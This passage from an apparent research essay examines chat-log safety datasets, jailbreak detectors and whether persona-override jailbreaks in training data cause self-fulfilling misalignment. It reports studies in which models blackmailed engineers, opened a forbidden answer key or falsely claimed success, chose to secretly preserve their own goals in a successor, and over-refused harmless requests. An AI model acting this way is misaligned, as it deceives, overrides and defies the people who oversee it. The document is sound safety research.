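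The 150 models were also far from secure. After correcting for the automatic judge's errors, the team found that attacks succeeded on average about 25% to 35% of the time, depending on the text used to train the base model. These models have only a billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. When the team repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data, the weaknesses again depended heavily on the base model, so that dependence isn't specific to WildJailbreak.

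*Olmo 3* uses WildJailbreak as a test and WildGuard as the judge. The first version of its 32-billion-parameter Think model gave safe replies to 25.6% of the harmful prompts, and version 3.1 did so for 71.7%. The score on harmless prompts fell from 99.7% to 92.3%, so the newer model seems to refuse more often when it shouldn't.

When the same logs are used for training, testing and judging, the model may never be trained to refuse a tactic missing from them, the test may not include it, and the judge may not detect the harm in the reply.

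Researchers were still using these datasets in late 2026. *ReSI* (2026) describes a method for improving a model's safety in repeated rounds and takes its safety prompts from WildJailbreak. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses WildJailbreak and WildGuard's data to train and test a detector. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes 48,429 of its 69,454 harmful requests from public sources from WildJailbreak. But it uses only the plain version of each request, which has GPT-4's wording and none of the tactics from the logs.

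### How quickly the attacks go out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how a detector performs as jailbreak prompts change. They combined their harmless WildChat prompts with 3,900 jailbreak prompts from February to December 2023. The jailbreak prompts came from Shen and colleagues' collection and from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted prompts and voted on them.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreak prompts at first and 5.5% nine months later. The old data was still useful because the detector caught most jailbreak prompts, but its miss rate had grown more than twentyfold.

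Each week, researchers had a jailbreak detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts, and worked as well as retraining on human labels.

The method depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, because the detector must recognise most new prompts to label them correctly. To catch unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues tried combining each suspicious prompt with other harmful questions to see whether a model would answer them. This test missed 4.1% of ordinary jailbreaks, more than the weekly detector did, but it caught some computer-generated attacks that the detector had missed.

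The results may overstate how well detection works now. Piet and colleagues included only single messages with reusable jailbreaks written by people, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. The study also ended in 2023, so it doesn't show how a detector trained on those prompts would perform today.

WildJailbreak can't be updated in this way because its tactics come from a fixed set of logs. The selection also left out many attempts from the same period, including those spread over several turns and those that failed against Tulu2-7B. Some of the omitted attempts could be the most useful for training, such as a calm request for help with fraud that no classifier flagged. *ReSI* uses WildJailbreak as a test of familiar attacks and a separate set for attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

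### Beyond English

MSafeTemp, a newer dataset, extends the old material to other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built it from 2,500 harmful English prompts in WildGuard's training data. A language model replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the new language. Some versions include local groups, places or events. Others have harmless words in the blanks and serve the same purpose as WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. MSafeTemp has training data in 44 languages and a separate test in 60.

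In the tests, compliance with harmful requests varied widely by language. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of 200 requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B, however, complied more often in English.

The team then fine-tuned several models on the new data. They took the general part of the training data from the mix Ai2 had made for Olmo 3 Instruct, but removed every example derived from WildGuard's data and every reply that opened with a refusal, so the refusals came from their own dataset. The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. Results are averaged over the 60 test languages, except for mathematics.

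| Stage | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |

The fine-tuning made Olmo much safer, including in languages that weren't in the training data, but it also caused a lot of over-refusal. The true increase in over-refusal may be smaller than the table suggests. When people checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

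The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed WildGuard's data from Olmo's training altogether. Ai2 had already trained the original model, and the team removed the old examples only from the additional training.

The replacement data is also derived from what the team removed. If the 2,500 starting prompts were a random selection of the harmful ones in WildGuard's data, only about 70 were real messages from the logs. The team took additional jailbreak wording from ready-made templates and translated it. MSafeTemp therefore covers many more languages but doesn't show how their speakers try to jailbreak chatbots. WildChat's many Chinese and Russian conversations would be a good place to look for tactics that can't be found in translated English prompts.

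## Do the logs teach models how people treat AI?

Nobody seems to have tested whether jailbreak attempts in chat logs change how later models behave towards people. The concern is reasonable, because experiments show that descriptions of AI in a model's early training can affect its choices. However, the logs contain much less of this material than the largest experiments used, and instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the replies.

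Many persona overrides describe the chatbot's rules as confinement and invite a free character to come out. The concern is that a model trained on thousands of these messages might learn that people coerce AI systems, or that its polite manner hides another self.

### The case for concern

Researchers call the general idea self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions. Alex Turner's 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* argues that a model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if, during pretraining (the first stage of training), it learns to predict blog posts about powerful AI with bad goals. But Turner described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

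The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the character that a chatbot plays. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, developers first asked models to play a helpful AI assistant when the training data contained no examples of one, which left much of the character undefined. People then wrote about chatbots, and their writing entered the training data and filled in the character for the next generation of models.

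In a reply to comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that chatbots tend to describe their training as making something that already existed more compliant. A model would then naturally see training as coercion of a "truer" self. People would worry about abuse if someone kept announcing that they had been brought up to be "helpful" and "harmless". This criticism is about how companies train chatbots, but persona overrides present training in much the same way, as a constraint on a truer self.

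Another version of the argument concerns AI systems that might one day have feelings. In the forum discussion *Will the outputs and reactions of non-sentient systems eventually be absorbed*, one participant doesn't remember early childhood but has made records of it part of a personal story. A future model might treat records of today's chatbots as its own past in the same way. People who write to a chatbot now would then also be writing to every later model that learns from those records.

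In the strongest version of the concern, a model has to work out how an AI behaves, and chat logs are unusually direct evidence because they show real people talking to real chatbots. If some of those people threaten the chatbot or insist that its good behaviour is a mask, a later model trained on the logs might come to expect such treatment. It might then become less honest with people or, when its safety training gives no clear guidance, act like the "free" character that some jailbreaks ask for.

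Some evidence suggests that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had not covered such situations well enough, so the models reverted to expectations about AI from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude. Persona overrides also rename the chatbot, so they may similarly push a model away from its trained character.

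Researchers can test whether the logs change a model's conduct without settling whether models have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. A model could learn to call itself a prisoner without feeling anything, and old chat logs might not affect a model that does have feelings. The forum argument, however, depends partly on future models having feelings.

### Objections

Most developers train only on the chatbot's replies, so a new model doesn't learn to write the user's description of the chatbot's confinement. But if the original chatbot accepted the role the user gave it and boasted about its freedom, the new model learns to write that boast.

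Many projects also drop most copies of popular prompts, along with their replies, or replace the original replies with a newer model's. Replacement removes any boasts in the original replies, but the new replies may contain similar ones if the newer model also plays the role.

Most of the known jailbreak attempts in WildChat sought erotica, and the users probably had little interest in freeing an AI. This is a weaker objection because a model is trained only on the text, and a user who wants a sexual story may still paste in a story about escape. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the logged persona overrides describe the rules as confinement.

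A broader objection is that later training overwhelms what a model learned earlier. In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, evhub agreed with most of it but doubted that talking about future alignment problems substantially affects whether they occur. An experiment from January 2026 gives some idea of how much of the earlier learning survives later training.

### An experiment on descriptions of AI

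In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

The team trained one model on this text unchanged. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the web text. They trained other models on the unchanged text plus artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, with the AI behaving badly in one set and well in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. In a version that took less compute, the team added 500 million tokens of these documents only at the end of training.

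The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the new system follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The team had written artificial documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 to check whether the effects spread.

All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training on Olmo 3 data, which included WildChat conversations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on the 2,671 questions when told they were an AI.

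| What the model read about AI | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI, at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI, at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% |

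The results support the general idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. Ordinary discussion of AI led the models to make worse choices. Documents about well-behaved AI greatly improved their choices, and most of that improvement lasted through tuning.

The bad documents had a less lasting effect. Adding them at the end of training raised the misaligned share by 28.8 percentage points before tuning but only 6.5 points after tuning. The model trained on them throughout ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If that also applies to jailbreak attempts, including them in pretraining might do little harm or even help.

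The team trained each model in the experiment only once because repeating the pretraining was too expensive. The models were small, and picking one of two answers is much simpler than dealing with a hostile person. The effects also seem fairly narrow, because the added documents made little difference on a test of general personality traits.

#### Why this doesn't test the logs

All the models were tuned on the same WildChat conversations, so those conversations can't explain the differences between them. To test what effect the logs had, the team would have had to vary them between models.

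The artificial documents describe what an AI does, such as scheming against its developers, which gives a model an example to copy. The argument that logs teach models how people treat AI is mainly about what people do to an AI. A model trained on a user's threats has to infer how an AI would respond, and the next message in the log is often a polite refusal.

Removing discussion of AI doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreaks either. The list of filtered terms included "OpenAI", so the filter would have removed any web page with a persona override that mentioned the company. But it also removed news, research and fiction about AI, and removing any of these could have caused the improvement.

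The experiment weakens one objection to the treatment-record argument. Its settings list loss masking as off, which normally means the models learned to predict users' messages as well as the replies. A developer who copies this setup would train a model to write the jailbreak prompts in WildChat.

WildChat's known jailbreak prompts also contain much less text than the documents that Tice and colleagues added. Even if each of the 9,845 prompts were 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 10 million tokens, a fiftieth of the smallest of those document sets.

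Smaller amounts of text can matter when the training is concentrated. Kutasov and colleagues significantly reduced bad behaviour with only 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI. They trained a base model on these stories and then on a small set of ordinary chats, so the stories weren't diluted by billions of other tokens. Tice and colleagues, however, got poor results from fiction, including classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI. They suspect that too much of the text was about plot and scenery.

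Kutasov and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching a model the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Articles and similar documents taught the facts better than questions and answers in chat form. They think a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chats how to use it. If so, a news article about people jailbreaking chatbots may teach a model more about how people treat AI than jailbreak conversations used for instruction tuning.

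### Could the logs become pretraining text?

In pretraining, a model normally learns to predict a whole document, including anything a user typed. A copied chat log would therefore teach it to predict users' persona overrides as well as the replies.

The clearest case involves a different collection of AI transcripts. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, the model's pretraining data included about 150,000 publicly released transcripts from an experiment on an earlier Claude model. The experiment used a fictional story in which a chicken company had a say in Claude's training, but the transcripts were missing the instructions that explained the story.

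An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned the company or acted as if it had the missing instructions. When one user asked how it was, it listed goals in its reasoning such as avoiding support for animal welfare. This happened most often when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. Anthropic believes the large number of transcripts and their distinctive format both contributed.

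This is strong evidence that a model can learn a false story about its own treatment from released transcripts, but weaker evidence of wider harm. Anthropic ran several small tests and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly. Further training mostly removed the false details. The company also began adding machine-readable markers to its released transcripts so that developers could exclude them.

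The public logs differ in how easily they could end up in pretraining data. ShareGPT conversations were ordinary web pages, and Yan and colleagues found many other shared chats in the Internet Archive. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are mainly downloadable datasets, so a web crawler may miss them unless someone has reposted the conversations.

Even a page that such a program finds may not reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages of nonsense that people generate to trap AI companies' web crawlers. The researchers reproduced the filters used for FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from a large archive of web pages, and only 3% of the nonsense pages passed. One crawl had captured 34 of these pages, so about one should have survived, and the researchers found one in FineWeb. Readable conversations might pass more often, but nobody seems to have done the same count for chat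 logs.

Chat logs can also enter midtraining data more deliberately, through instruction-tuning sets. *Olmo 3* lists 1.1 billion tokens from "Tulu 3 SFT" in its midtraining data, or 1.1% of the total. Tülu 3's instruction-tuning mix included WildChat conversations, so the set probably contains some of them. But it has about twice as many documents as that mix, so the amount of WildChat text in it is unclear.

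Models can also learn persona overrides from the websites where people shared them. Those pages would stay online even if jailbreak attempts were removed from the chat logs.

### Rejection within a conversation

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on treatment and conduct. It defines "functional welfare" as behaviour that resembles signs of doing well or badly and varies with how well a model represents itself as doing. It leaves aside whether the model matters morally.

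Researchers repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that its answers were wrong. In one test, the model answered ordinary WildChat requests, and another model rated its replies for frustration. Replies after four rejections scored 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in conversations without rejections.

In a separate test, the model received either seven rejections or seven neutral messages, then had a chance to misbehave by opening a forbidden answer key, falsely claiming success, agreeing with a false statement or giving up. It misbehaved 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% after the neutral messages. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key.

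This shows that treatment can affect a model's conduct within the same conversation, but not that a model learns from records of how people treated other models. Rejecting an answer is also different from coercion, and opening an answer key breaks a rule without directly harming the user.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite another study, in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responds to harm aimed at the model. Conversations that triggered this pattern never led the model to choose a harmful option. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, models that had almost never chosen harmful options did so in 25% to 75% of trials. Ordinary hostile messages may therefore have much weaker effects than experiments that alter a model directly.

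Training can also make a model less sensitive to rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own mathematics solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing errors. Given the same histories of seven rejections, the fine-tuned model misbehaved about 16 percentage points less often than the original. It also misbehaved less after neutral messages, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to rejection.

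### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would need to separate the story of confinement from the rest of the jailbreak attempt. For example, two versions of the library chatbot's training data could pair the same reply with different user messages. In one, the user writes that the librarians have locked away the chatbot's true self, a pirate, who is now free to name the murderer. In the other, the user asks the chatbot to answer as a pirate and name the murderer.

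Researchers would make thousands of such pairs from logged persona overrides, then train one model on each version and a third on the same amount of ordinary conversation. If the first two models behaved alike but differently from the third, the difference would come from the compliant replies or the role play, and the story of confinement would have no effect.

The team would need to repeat the test with the loss on the whole conversation and with the loss only on the replies, to see whether the effect depends on learning the user's words. They should also try several amounts of jailbreak text, including the small share found in real logs, and train each model with several random seeds.

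Every model would then go through the same instruction tuning. The final tests should measure how the models treat people, such as whether a model deceives rude users more often than polite ones or gives worse help to someone who has threatened it. Asking a model whether it feels trapped would not be enough, because it could repeat the story from its training without acting on it.

Such a test should not need much compute. Tice and colleagues have released their models, and in the version that used less compute, the final stage added only 1 billion tokens to the 550 billion the models had already seen. If training on large amounts of the confinement story, with the loss computed on every word, made no difference, developers could reasonably stop worrying about it in the logs. If the story mattered only in large amounts, the few million tokens of known jailbreak prompts in WildChat would probably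 still be harmless.
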